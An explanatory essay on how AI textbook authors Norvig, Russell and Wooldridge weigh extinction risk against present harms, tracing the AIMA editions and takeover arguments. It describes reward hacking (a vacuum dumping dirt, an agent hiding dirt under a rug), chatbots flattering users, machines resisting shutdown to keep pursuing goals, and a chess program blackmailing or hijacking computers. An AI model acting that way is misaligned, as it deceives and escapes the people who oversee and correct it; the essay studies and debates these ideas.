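# AI textbook authors who put present harms ahead of extinction risk

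## Who are these authors, and what do they disagree about?

Some leading researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) warn that future AI could kill every human being. Others in the field consider that outcome remote, find the warnings overdramatized, or think the harm AI already does should come first. Textbook authors are also divided. Michael Wooldridge, who wrote a widely taught introduction to systems of many interacting programs, and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard introduction to AI, have both emphasized more immediate problems. Norvig's coauthor, Stuart Russell, is among the best-known scientists warning that AI could cause human extinction.

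### The authors

Norvig (born 1956) has worked in universities, government and industry. At NASA's Ames Research Center, his team wrote the first autonomous software to command a spacecraft. He then spent twenty years at Google, where as director of research he oversaw the search algorithms and built the teams for machine translation, speech recognition and computer vision. In 2021 he joined Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI to develop teaching materials. Stanford HAI's *Peter Norvig* (2021), an interview from that autumn, reports that about 1,500 universities used his book with Russell, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (AIMA). In 2011 Norvig helped put Stanford's introductory AI course online. About 100,000 people signed up and 16,000 finished. He considered this only half a success because the course had reached people who were already highly motivated.

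Russell earned a physics degree at Oxford and a computer science doctorate at Stanford, then joined the University of California, Berkeley, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Stuart Russell*. The World Economic Forum's *Stuart Russell* lists machine learning, planning and probabilistic reasoning among his research fields, with AI safety and autonomous weapons added later. He founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and his book *Human Compatible* (2019) argues that AI researchers have been specifying their machines' goals in a dangerous way.

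Wooldridge (born 1966) is a professor at Oxford and a former head of its computer science department. His textbook, *An Introduction to MultiAgent Systems*, came out in 2002, with a revised edition in 2009. Of the three, he is the most prominent public explainer of AI, at least in Britain. His literary agency's page, *Michael Wooldridge* (Felicity Bryan Associates), lists two popular books on AI, the Royal Institution's 2023 Christmas Lectures and the Royal Society's 2025 Michael Faraday Prize.

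People who write general AI textbooks tend to be generalists. AIMA has to cover logic, search, planning and probability as well as machine learning, whichever is popular at the time. For more than a decade the most popular approach has been deep learning, which means training networks of many layers of simple units on large amounts of data until they give the right outputs. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) credits Ian Goodfellow and Yoshua Bengio with the standard deep learning textbook. Norvig, Russell and Wooldridge made their names with other methods and regard deep learning as one part of AI.

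Russell and Norvig are not hostile to deep learning. Norvig's teams at Google worked on translation, speech and vision, all of which deep learning has transformed. In a podcast debate with the psychologist Steven Pinker, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (Future of Life Institute, June 2020), Russell called the results of deep learning wonderful, but said it was no more the whole of AI than group theory is the whole of mathematics. He complained of students who wanted to skip the AI course and go straight to the deep learning one. Speaking more than two years before ChatGPT's release, he expected perhaps another decade of progress without major new ideas, after which progress would stall unless researchers brought the older ideas back in.

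### The terms

An *agent* is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them to pursue an objective. A program that monitors share prices and trades without human intervention is an agent.

A *multi-agent system* consists of several agents that interact, cooperate or compete. Wooldridge gave an everyday example to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2020). If two people want to meet, their phone assistants could arrange a time with each other, without either assistant bothering the other person. Since the owners may want different things, he analyses these interactions with game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. A multi-agent system can go wrong even if none of its agents is especially clever. As an example, Wooldridge cited the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, in which automated markets lost billions of dollars within minutes.

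Russell uses the term *standard model* for building machines to maximize a fixed objective that humans specify. If an extremely powerful machine's only objective is to cure cancer, giving people tumours to experiment on them counts as progress. Pinker objected that no sensible engineer would give a machine a single goal. Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference, because even a thousand goals add up to one ranking of possible futures, and that ranking will omit something people care about. For example, nobody listing human values would think to include the colour of the sky, yet many people would be upset if a machine changed it.

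*Human-centered AI* judges AI by whom it serves, whom it harms and how far it supports people instead of replacing them. In the Stanford HAI interview, Norvig also started from the idea of AI as optimization. He said the field used to ask which algorithm optimizes best, but now that it has good algorithms, the more pressing questions are what to optimize, in whose interests, and whether anyone is left out. For example, he would want to know whose applications are missing from a job-application sorting program's data, as well as how accurately the program sorts. Norvig and Russell therefore both worry about the choice of objective, though they draw different lessons from it.

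*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI competent across most intellectual tasks. One system that could do passable work as a doctor, an advertiser and a sales representative would be a fair candidate. Authors set the threshold very differently, so two people who expect the same machines can disagree about whether AGI is near. Norvig and a coauthor argued in a 2023 essay that AGI is already here.

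*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task. A machine that could outplan generals, chief executives and scientists would qualify, but a program that can only play the board game Go would not, even if it beats everyone.

*Extinction risk* is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans, for instance through a machine-designed plague. *Existential risk* also includes the permanent loss of humanity's control or prospects. If machines permanently took over every important decision but kept people comfortable, the loss would be existential even if nobody died.

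*Present harms* are the damage that existing or imminent AI systems do. In 2020, for example, Wooldridge worried about software that monitors and directs an employee's every action.

### Five claims

People who play down extinction risk may be making any of five claims, which are easy to run together:

- Extinction by AI is improbable.
- Nobody has shown a plausible path by which AI would cause it.
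- Talk of extinction takes attention and resources from present harms. This is the *distraction argument*.
- Present harms should come before extinction risk in attention or policy, whatever the probability of extinction. This is the *ranking claim*.
- AGI is far off.

These questions call for different kinds of evidence. Estimating the probability of extinction requires forecasting. Whether a plausible path to extinction exists depends on the details of the mechanism and on whether people could interrupt it. One could test the distraction argument by counting news stories, grants and laws. How far off AGI is depends on how the technology progresses and how one defines AGI. The ranking claim is partly a value judgement, so measurement alone would not settle it.

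The claims are separate enough that each member of a five-person government committee could accept only one and reject the rest.

The statistician puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand, but she can describe how it might happen, and she expects AGI within ten years. She wants extinction risk dealt with first, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths.

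The engineer has never seen a convincing account of how AI would kill everyone, or of why it couldn't. Until someone produces one, he puts the chance at one in five.

The press officer has counted headlines and found that stories about extinction displace stories about unfair decisions. She therefore accepts that the distraction argument is true of newspapers, but she thinks the extinction stories are worth the lost coverage.

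The doctor fears extinction and thinks it could come soon. He sees no sign that discussing it harms work on other problems. He would still put present harms first, because hospitals know how to fix a biased diagnostic program, while nobody knows how to control a superintelligence.

The historian expects AGI to arrive in eighty years and to be lethal. She wants the work to start now because it may take that long.

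None of the five is inconsistent. The claims partly support each other, because the lack of a plausible path is a reason to lower one's estimate of the probability, and a distant AGI leaves more time for present harms. But each of these steps needs its own argument.

Russell is one of the best-known people to warn of extinction, but in the podcast debate he said that he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, and he expected people to respond by either making the technology provably safe or restricting it severely. His optimism thus depended on people taking the danger seriously, and he rejected the distraction argument in the same debate. He compared the discussion to nuclear engineering, where someone has to ask what happens if the molten sodium meets the water before anyone can design a reactor that keeps them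 apart.

Pinker thought the worry about extinction was misplaced and complained that it used up talent needed to work on climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and Alzheimer's disease. A person can therefore call the extinction debate a distraction without believing that AI's present harms should come first.

### Three public letters

Signatures have served as evidence of where researchers stand, and they are only as informative as the texts above them.

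The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) calls for more research to ensure that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and do what people want. It refers in general terms to "potential pitfalls" and does not mention extinction.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (30 May 2023) says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't give a probability or propose a policy.

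The third letter calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on the letter on 22 October.

Russell signed all three, Norvig at least the first two and Wooldridge at least the first. The 2015 letter commits signatories to so little that a person could sign it while accepting all five claims. The 2023 statement is harder to reconcile with the distraction argument. Read strictly, it is compatible with the ranking claim, because it compares extinction risk with pandemics and nuclear war and leaves out present harms. The 2025 letter demands a particular policy, although Russell played down how drastic it is. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders,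 Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

### Who has claimed what

Wooldridge comes closest to fitting the full description. In the ACM interview he complained that the "Hollywood dream" draws attention away from problems that already call for concern, naming algorithmic bias, fake news and the monitoring of workers. He was criticizing hype about human-like machines being close, and he mentioned Hollywood "nightmares" in passing but not extinction by name. The headline of his May 2026 Guardian interview, reproduced in AInauten's *I don’t worry about a robot takeover*, is more direct. But not worrying about a takeover is compatible with more than one estimate of its probability.

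In a 2021 interview, Norvig called some questions "more pressing" than the choice of algorithm. Extinction risk did not come up in the interview, so the remark is weak evidence that he would rank those questions above it.

The table covers the statements discussed so far. An empty cell means that they include nothing from that author on the claim.

| Claim | Wooldridge | Norvig | Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
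| Extinction is improbable | May 2026: does not worry about a "robot takeover" (headline) | | June 2020: not "particularly plausible" |
| No plausible path to extinction | | | Rejects it, June 2020: the standard model could lead to loss of control |
| Talk of extinction distracts from present harms | October 2020, about the "Hollywood dream" | Hard to square with his signature of May 2023 | Rejects it, June 2020: people cannot fix a failure they never discuss |
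| Present harms should come first | October 2020: the issues to be concerned about "now" | October 2021, but only in comparison with algorithms | |
| AGI is far off | October 2020: the idea that "true" AI is very close is unrealistic | Rejects it, 2023: general intelligence is already here | June 2020: superintelligence not imminent, but likely by 2100 |

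## What do the textbooks say about extinction?

Interviews and signatures reveal almost nothing about Norvig's opinion of extinction risk, but he and Russell discuss whether AI could end the human race in several pages of AIMA. Over the book's four editions (1995, 2003, 2010 and 2020), the discussion of danger moved from the back of the book to the opening chapter, and the argument changed. The later argument depends on an idea from the technical chapters that Russell now calls the standard model.

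### The standard model

The first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook gave a general description of an intelligent agent and showed how earlier AI research fitted into it. Russell recalls this in *TI pioneer*, a 2026 interview with ERR Novaator, the science site of Estonia's public broadcaster. Some researchers had built only part of an agent, while others had built a whole agent for a restricted environment. In each case the agent was meant to maximize some measure of success.

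The designer begins with a *performance measure*, a rule for scoring what happens in the agent's surroundings. A route planner scores well by finding the shortest path, a game program by winning, and a kitchen robot by frying the egg.

The agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it has to work with averages. For each action it multiplies the value of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, then adds up the results. The total is the action's *expected utility*:

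EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

Here a is the action, s is an outcome, P(s | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(s) is a number for how good the outcome is. The agent takes the action with the highest total, observes the result and calculates again. David Poole and Alan Mackworth justify the formula in *Planning with Uncertainty*, a chapter of their AI textbook, where they start from a few axioms about rational preference and prove a theorem about how to measure preferences. Readers who reject the theorem's consequences therefore have to reject at least one of the axioms.

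The formula doesn't determine the values of U. Russell and Norvig's example is a self-driving car. Suppose (the numbers are only for illustration) that a trip carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury. If U counts only injuries, driving has a negative expected utility and staying in the garage scores zero, so the car never leaves. If a safe arrival is worth 1 point and an injury is worth −1,000, driving scores about 0.9 and the car goes. If an injury is worth −100,000, driving scores about −9 and the car stays parked. The designer can't work out which number is right from facts about roads or engines, and someone still has to decide how much the car may annoy other drivers or shake up its passenger.

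### The vacuum cleaner

A badly chosen measure can produce absurd behaviour even in a simple machine. Lecture slides from Drake University give two ways to score a vacuum-cleaner agent. One awards a point for each square of dirt the machine cleans during an eight-hour shift. The other awards a point per minute for each clean square and subtracts a point for each move.

A machine works an eight-hour shift in a room of two squares, both dirty. Each minute it can collect the dirt beneath it, dump the dirt it holds, move to the other square or wait. The sensible course is to clean both squares and then wait for the rest of the shift. Another machine stays on its first square and spends the whole shift repeatedly collecting and dumping the same dirt.

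| Performance measure | Cleans both squares, then waits | Collects and dumps on one square |
|---|---|---|
| One point per square of dirt collected | 2 | 240 |
| One point per clean square per minute, minus one per move | 957 | 240 |

On the first measure, 240 is the highest possible score. The second machine therefore works perfectly, and the fault lies in what its designer asked for. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) credits the dust-dumping vacuum cleaner to AIMA's third edition and classes it as *reward hacking*, along with a racing boat in a computer game that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. The paper distinguishes this from a *negative side effect*, where the designer leaves something out. Its example is a robot that drives through lava to reach a pot of gold because the designer never specified a sensible penalty for lava.

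The lesson on the Drake slides is to score the state of the floor, not the behaviour the designer expects to produce it. That fixes the dumping if the machine's sensors report the floor correctly. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a simulation in which they don't. The agent moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty, and can either carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. Its reward goes up whenever a dirty cell stops looking dirty, so hiding the dirt earns reward and takes less effort than disposing of it. The experimenters built this loophole on purpose, so the simulation shows how the mechanism works but can't show how often designers leave such loopholes by accident.

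Russell sees something similar in current chatbots. He told ERR Novaator that their training rewards them for pleasing users, so they give the answer a user hopes for even when it is false.

*The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides by Russell, adds two steps that lead from a nonlethal failure, such as a cleaning machine leaving a floor dusty, towards catastrophe. The first is that when a measure omits something people value, the best-scoring plan often pushes it to an extreme. For example, a cleaning machine that isn't rewarded for being quiet has no reason to stop at midnight. The second is that a machine improves its odds of reaching almost any goal by staying switched on and by acquiring computing power, money and materials. A very capable machine could thus resist its owners without malice while pursuing a goal that looked harmless. Both steps describe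 an ideal maximizer, and showing that real systems behave like one takes further evidence.

### What Russell says he missed

Russell told ERR Novaator that the first edition already contained examples of the problem, and he began to describe the little robot vacuum cleaner as one of them. What he failed to notice at the time was that the whole framework rested on a questionable assumption, since in the real world nobody can put everything that matters into a single performance measure. He made the same admission at a conference in Munich. According to Koch, in *Germansplaining*, he said that his 1994 textbook had missed the "King Midas problem", after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. (Russell dates the first edition to 1994, a year before the date it carries.)

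Russell and Norvig had considered what would happen if AI succeeded. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell recalls "a fairly balanced picture" in 1994, in which the benefits could be enormous. Two passages in his lecture slides probably come from an early edition of the textbook, since one uses "our" as coauthors would. In one, AI researchers are as confused by the question "What if you succeed?" as the literary theorists in a David Lodge novel are when asked what would follow if they were right. The other mentions two futurists, Edward Fredkin and Hans Moravec, who had suggested that humanity's survival might matter less once it had created higher intelligences. It ends with "Something to think about, anyway," a tone very different from that of Russell's later warnings.

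ERR Novaator's interviewer asked why the early editions had no chapters on safety and ethics. Russell replied that he couldn't remember any computer science textbook with an ethics chapter, and that no lecturer had mentioned ethics in any course during his doctorate. The field was young and concentrated on making useful things. Computer scientists probably also thought they worked in a purely digital world, where a picture on a screen can't kill or imprison anyone. That stopped being a good excuse once courts began using programs to help decide who should be jailed.

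His answer explains why there was no chapter, but his book covered more than he suggests. The closing part of the second edition already dealt with the ethical implications of AI, and the third edition had a section on ethics and risk that ended by discussing human extinction.

### The third edition

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on keeping superintelligent AI safe, reproduces much of that section in *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013). MIRI was openly pleased that a mainstream textbook had taken up its concerns.

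Russell and Norvig list six risks. Five of them are job losses, too much or too little leisure, a lost sense of human uniqueness, harmful uses of AI and a loss of accountability. They give each of these a paragraph or two. They give the sixth, under the heading "The Success of AI might mean the end of the human race", three and a half pages. By space alone, they put extinction ahead of present harms, though an unfamiliar argument takes longer to explain than a familiar one.

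They ask whether an AI system is more dangerous than ordinary software, and look at three ways in which it might be.

One risk is that an AI system could misjudge the state of the world. For example, a missile defence system might detect an attack that isn't happening and launch a counterattack that kills billions, even if the system isn't superintelligent and its goal was well chosen.

Another risk is that the designers could specify the wrong utility function. If they ask a powerful system to minimize human suffering, its best plan is to kill everyone quickly, because people will always find some way to suffer while they are alive. The 2010 edition therefore already described the King Midas problem near the end of the book, but the earlier chapters still taught students to build agents that maximize whatever measure they are given.

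They think the most serious danger, and one unique to AI, is that a system could learn behaviour that nobody intended. They quote the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Its successors would be better still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added the condition that the first such machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

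Russell and Norvig then discuss Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who helped found MIRI. He wanted designers to build in friendliness, meaning a desire not to harm humans, from the start. Russell and Norvig see problems with any way of doing this. If designers fix the machine's values permanently, those values go out of date. A powerful agent with the prevailing morals of 1800 would now be fighting to bring back slavery and take away women's right to vote. If designers let the values develop, the machine might reason that humans kill insects partly because insect brains are primitive, and that human brains are primitive compared with its own.

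Russell and Norvig describe the task as one of *mechanism design*, which means setting rules so that agents pursuing their own ends produce an acceptable overall result, with checks and balances on systems that change over time. Some readers commenting on a 2011 blog post, *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, doubted that Yudkowsky had said this. One argued that Russell and Norvig had either misunderstood him or quietly replaced his view with their own. Another thought the wording was loose because the book was for beginners. The first reader has a point, since the book explains the precise meaning of mechanism design in an earlier chapter. Some of the judgement in these pages may be Russell and Norvig's own, even where they seem to be summarising other people's opinions.

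The textbook authors write that "you need safeguards" for any program that can learn and alter itself. They say this after giving an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a program seizes the Earth's resources to build supercomputers and prove a mathematical conjecture. In the published excerpts, they give no probability or date for extinction.

### The fourth edition

Pearson's catalogue lists 28 April 2020 as the publication date of the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence*. The book's opening chapter has a new section, "Beneficial machines", in which Russell and Norvig write that the standard model "is probably not the right model in the long run". The section is excerpted in a blog post on the book's treatment of the alignment problem.

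Russell and Norvig note that researchers have always dealt with bad objectives in a laboratory or simulator by resetting the system, correcting the objective and trying again. Once a system is acting in the real world, the damage happens before anyone can correct it, and they add that more intelligent systems do more damage. They return to chess, where the objective of winning seems harmless. A machine able to act beyond the board might blackmail its opponent, bribe the audience to rustle during the opponent's thinking time or hijack extra computers. These actions would be rational, because winning is the only objective its designers gave it.

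The argument is weakest in claiming that people can't reset a deployed system. Companies routinely correct software after release. A first mistake would lead to catastrophe only if it were too large to undo or the machine could prevent people from correcting it. The chess example makes the second possibility easy to imagine but doesn't show that it is likely.

Later in the chapter, in "Risks and Benefits of AI", Russell and Norvig begin with the benefits, then list misuses that were already apparent, such as weapons, surveillance, biased decisions and threats to jobs and cybersecurity. After that, they introduce superintelligence with the *gorilla problem*: gorillas and humans descend from the same primate, and gorillas now have almost no control over their future. If superhuman AI would leave people with as little control, they write, perhaps researchers should stop work on it and give up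 the benefits.

Gorillas still exist, so the example illustrates existential risk but not necessarily extinction. The threat in the opening chapter is therefore broader than the one in the 2010 heading, since it includes outcomes that humans survive.

Russell and Norvig then reject the comparison of AI to a mysterious black box from outer space. People design AI systems, so if the machines took control it would be "the result of a design failure". They propose building machines that pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. They also concede that almost all the technical material in the edition still follows the standard model, which they criticize in chapter 1.

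The philosophy chapter near the end also has a new title. Pearson's page for the global edition of *Artificial Intelligence* lists it as "Philosophy, Ethics, and Safety of AI". In it, Russell and Norvig discuss two obstacles to learning what people want: people's choices are an unreliable guide to their preferences, and people may not have consistent preferences.

### What the pages show about Norvig

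A coauthor's name on a book is some evidence that he accepts its contents. It would be odd for Norvig to publish these arguments twice, ten years apart and more forcefully the second time, if he thought nobody had described a plausible way for AI to escape control. The passages are therefore evidence against attributing that claim to him.

The textbooks are much weaker evidence of how worried Norvig is. The fourth edition's criticism of the standard model sounds like Russell, who probably drafted it. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell attributes the model's failure to "the difficulty of specifying objectives completely and correctly", and the textbook has nearly the same phrase. His lecture slides also use "provably beneficial", the textbook's term for the machines its authors ultimately want. Coauthors often let each other decide what a section says, and Norvig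 could have agreed that the problem belonged in an introductory course without sharing Russell's sense of urgency.

The sentence about design failure is consistent with either man's views. An optimistic engineer can read it as reassurance, because preventing design failures is an engineer's job, while a pessimist will notice that engineers don't prevent all of them. The excerpts don't state whether extinction risk should come before or after present harms. The third edition gives extinction the most space and the fourth covers the familiar misuses first, but neither arrangement amounts to a position on which should take priority.

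The title page of the global fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* also lists Wooldridge among nine contributing writers, along with Ian Goodfellow and Judea Pearl. He presumably helped with the chapter on multi-agent decisions, his own field, which would be no reason to attribute the gorilla problem to him. Norvig is more responsible for it because he co-wrote the whole book.

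### A fifth edition

Discussing what he and Norvig would change in a fifth edition, Russell told ERR Novaator he thinks the fourth, which they put together in 2019, already covers the foundations of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. The book explains how to build the networks and train them on huge amounts of text, and it includes passages generated by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. At the time, people expected such passages to be grammatical but not true.

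The first addition would be scale, since the models and their data have grown enormously. The second would be *post-training*, in which developers teach a trained language model to answer helpfully and politely and to refuse some requests, such as a request for help poisoning someone. The third would be *reasoning*, in which the model works through a problem before it answers. Russell compares this to chess, where a player makes some moves immediately and thinks hard about others. He considers the broad picture clear but says that detailed theory is lacking, so these additions wouldn't require a very large revision.

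He would keep the older chapters because he thinks the current enthusiasm for language models is partly a fashion. In the mid-1980s the fashion was for expert systems, programs built from rules that specialists supplied. He argues that if everyone had dropped neural networks then, there would be no large language models now.

His list contains no new argument about extinction, but post-training is directly relevant to the old one, because developers use it to try to make a system act in people's interests. A fifth edition would have to consider whether human feedback is a better way to specify an objective than writing one down. Russell's complaint about flattering chatbots suggests that he has doubts.

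### Other textbooks

Poole and Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* is the closest of the other books to AIMA, since it also introduces the whole field through agents. The first edition came out in 2010, the same year as AIMA's third, and has a section called *Social and Ethical Consequences*. Poole and Mackworth expect AI to have profound psychological, economic and legal effects, and say they can only "skim the surface" of them. They treat autonomous agents partly as the next stage of technology, with the usual worries about its impact, and partly as "a profound discontinuity", because such agents perceive and decide for themselves. Russell and Norvig's argument also starts from the second view. The book is a second counterexample to the idea that AI textbooks of the time left ethics out, although it too covers ethics in a section rather than a chapter.

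Wooldridge's *An Introduction to MultiAgent Systems* and *Multiagent Systems* (2009), by Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown, are more specialized. They teach how agents communicate, bargain, vote and bid against each other, and they rely heavily on game theory. Readers wouldn't look in such books for an author's opinion of human extinction, so how much space either book gives the subject would reveal little about what its authors believe.

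A researcher's subject does affect which dangers come to mind, though. Game theorists normally take each player's preferences as given and ask what happens when the players meet. Russell worries about where a machine's preferences come from. A specialist in multi-agent systems is better prepared to notice trouble between machines, as in the Flash Crash.

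## Why do Wooldridge and others call a machine takeover implausible?

Wooldridge has given much the same reasons for doubting a machine takeover since 2020, when his popular history of AI, *The Road to Conscious Machines*, came out. He rejects the story of a machine that keeps making itself smarter until nobody can stop it. He thinks anyone who looks at how a chatbot works will see that it can't escape. He says nobody has given him a plausible account of how AI would threaten humanity's existence, and he thinks the idea grips people because it repeats a very old story.

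Wooldridge told Fox News in 2023, "I don't discount existential concerns about AI," but he called them speculative and thought the risk of nuclear war over Ukraine was a much better reason to worry.

### The runaway machine

The *singularity* is the supposed moment when machines as intelligent as people start improving themselves and the process gets out of control. In *Transcript for Interview with Michael Wooldridge*, Bi (2025) asked Wooldridge why part of his book was titled "The Singularity Is Bullshit". Wooldridge replied that the story was the plot of the Terminator films and was "deeply implausible". He had said nearly the same in Channel Eye's *TechWeek* (2020), adding that he wrote the book because press articles kept announcing an imminent intelligence explosion and he had waited a couple of years for somebody else to correct them.

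According to a reader's note on the book from 2021, he argues that AI needs better software as well as better hardware, and that software develops much more slowly. He says people who expect a singularity extrapolate from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

This is a good argument against any forecast that relies only on faster chips. It is weaker against I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which the machines do the designing. If software is the bottleneck, a program that writes better software works directly on it. The pace then depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Suppose the first takes a year. If each later improvement takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years, which is the singularity, though in practice something would run out first. If each takes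 twice as long, the fourth alone takes eight years, even with machines doing all the work. We can't infer which to expect from Moore's law or from the past slowness of human programmers.

Large language models greatly surprised Wooldridge. Evans (2023), in *With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about?*, quotes him comparing them to "weird things beamed down to Earth". He said they had suddenly made possible what was only philosophical debate "until three years ago", the year his book appeared. That surprise might reasonably have made him less confident that software always advances slowly.

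A takeover doesn't need a singularity. A company could build a dangerous system by ordinary means, with many engineers working for many years. Refuting the singularity argument therefore rules out only the fastest route to a takeover.

### What a chatbot can do

In the interview with Evans, Wooldridge said that people needn't worry about "ChatGPT crawling out of the computer and taking over", and that looking at how it works shows why. A chatbot receives some text, calculates a likely continuation piece by piece, and then does nothing until the next message arrives. Wooldridge called it a statistical algorithm with no mind on the other side of the screen, and he told Fox News that ChatGPT has more in common with a pocket calculator than with a human mind.

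For a program that only returns text this is mostly right, although text can persuade a person to do something. To make an agent, a developer connects the same kind of model to a second program that carries out commands. The model writes a command, and the second program runs it and returns the result as more text for the model to continue. This loop can go on for days. The model is still calculating likely continuations, but some of them are now commands that delete files or move money. Sinha, in *75 per cent chance that current AI development pathways would not lead*, quotes Russell making this distinction in February 2026. A chatbot tells you to send an email, while an agent can send it, post on social media or trade shares.

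Wooldridge, who has written a textbook about agents, was most excited in the 2023 interview by the prospect of language models interacting with each other, perhaps in something other than human language. His reassurance concerned ChatGPT as most people then used it. It would be unfair to him, and bad reasoning, to apply it to the systems he hoped somebody would build.

The point about minds doesn't settle much either. The chess program Stockfish beats every human player, and we can explain how without crediting it with a mind. Russell's argument about badly chosen objectives doesn't require machines to have minds, since it doesn't depend on their resenting anyone.

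By May 2026 Wooldridge was stressing a different limitation. Realtid's *Oxfordprofessorn*, a Swedish account of his Guardian interview, reports his favourite example, which is that today's models can't even find the kitchen in an unfamiliar house. He saw no clear path to AGI, by which he meant a machine that can think like a person. He had evidently thought so for some time, because Bi, in *The First 80 years of AI, and What Comes Next*, lists "Why Foundation Models Won't Lead to AGI" among the topics of their 2025 conversation. (Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots.)

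A forum post, *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, responds to this sort of example. In some positions, Stockfish has limitations that even a beginner can see. One kind is a *fortress*, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break down. These positions are rare, and Stockfish wins anyway. Similarly, an AI system could be hopeless in a kitchen and still be superb at breaking into computers.

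Robots' physical clumsiness is a fairly good reason to doubt that an AI will deliberately exterminate humanity in the near future, though a weak reason to doubt an AI cyberattack. Computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, all of which people currently supply. A machine that killed everyone before robots could run a power station would soon lose its own power. That would deter a system that plans ahead and needs to keep running. It wouldn't prevent a blunder such as the mistaken missile launch in Russell and Norvig's third edition, which could happen without any planning for the aftermath.

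### The missing scenario

Wooldridge told Evans in December 2023 that nobody had ever given him a plausible scenario for how AI might be an existential risk. Earlier that year, he had told Fox News that "it might be cleverer than us" wouldn't count as one.

Wooldridge's request for a mechanism is reasonable, because critics can check each step and engineers can look for one to block. Russell and Norvig had published scenarios years earlier, including one in which a machine told to minimize human suffering kills everyone. Wooldridge must therefore find such scenarios implausible, and the people who describe them haven't always made them more convincing. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) quotes Russell speculating that a superintelligent system might control physics in ways nobody understands, perhaps sucking the heat out of the atmosphere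 so that everyone freezes in twenty minutes. He was illustrating how hard the method is to predict, but the example would not answer Wooldridge because it doesn't explain the mechanism.

The demand can also be too strict, because extra detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to happen in exactly that way. Suppose there were a hundred mutually exclusive ways for AI to destroy humanity, each with a probability of one in a thousand. A sceptic could correctly dismiss each one as improbable, yet the total probability would be one in ten. These figures are made up, and the total is only right if each scenario really has that probability. If all hundred depend on a step that can't happen, such as a machine escaping human control, the total is zero however many scenarios are added.

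### Losing at chess

Russell told Sinha that humanity would lose a conflict with an AI it couldn't control, just as he loses to a machine at chess. He wasn't replying to Wooldridge, but the comparison suggests a reply. A club player facing Stockfish can be almost certain he will lose without knowing which moves will beat him. If he could predict the moves, he would be as good as Stockfish. So we should expect to lack a detailed scenario when the opponent is much stronger, and that lack shouldn't reassure us.

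Chess players can even put a number on such a prediction. The Elo system converts past results into ratings, and a player with rating A can expect this share of the points against an opponent with rating B:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

When Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, had a rating of 2853, one estimate for Stockfish was 3549. That 696-point gap gives Carlsen an expected score of about 0.018 per game, or just under two points in a hundred games, probably from draws. The Elo formula uses no information about openings or tactics.

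A chess rating is calculated from the results of a great many games, but nobody has a record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence from which to calculate one. This weakens the comparison, and Russell has to assume several things in his reply that are guaranteed in chess.

The chess analogy assumes that AI systems and people are in conflict. The rules of chess make one side's win the other side's loss, but an AI system's objectives might clash with people's only on some matters, or in ways that bargaining could settle. Russell also argues that a clash should be expected because machines need resources and need to stay switched on, but that argument is separate from the analogy.

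Russell's forecast that humans would lose to a machine assumes that the machine is much better at whatever decides the conflict. He defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans in every area, and he put the chance that the present push for it fails at about 75 per cent. His forecast applies only if somebody gets past the current technical limits.

It also assumes that skill can overcome the starting position. Stockfish can't win if it starts with only its king, however well it calculates. Chess players normally begin with equal pieces, see the whole board and can rehearse as often as they like. In a real conflict, people would begin with control of the power stations, factories and soldiers, and a machine would have to act on incomplete information and run experiments that take time.

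Wooldridge can't reasonably demand the exact steps of a takeover if a machine is in conflict with humans, is more capable than they are, and has enough resources to work with. He can still demand reasons to expect those three conditions, and he is right that "it might be cleverer than us" addresses only the machine's capability.

### Frankenstein and the Terminator

Bi asked Wooldridge why the takeover story has gained such a following. Wooldridge first said that an event most people find implausible still counts in a calculation of expected loss because it would be the worst thing ever. Bi then compared believers in existential risk to Christians who expected the world to end in their own lifetimes, and Wooldridge agreed. He said the story appeals to something primal. Parents dread that a child they have raised will turn on them, and in *Frankenstein* a man uses science to create life and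 loses control of it.

Other sceptics make the same point about culture. *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an autumn 2026 essay in Prospect, accuses the technology industry of exploiting a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines.

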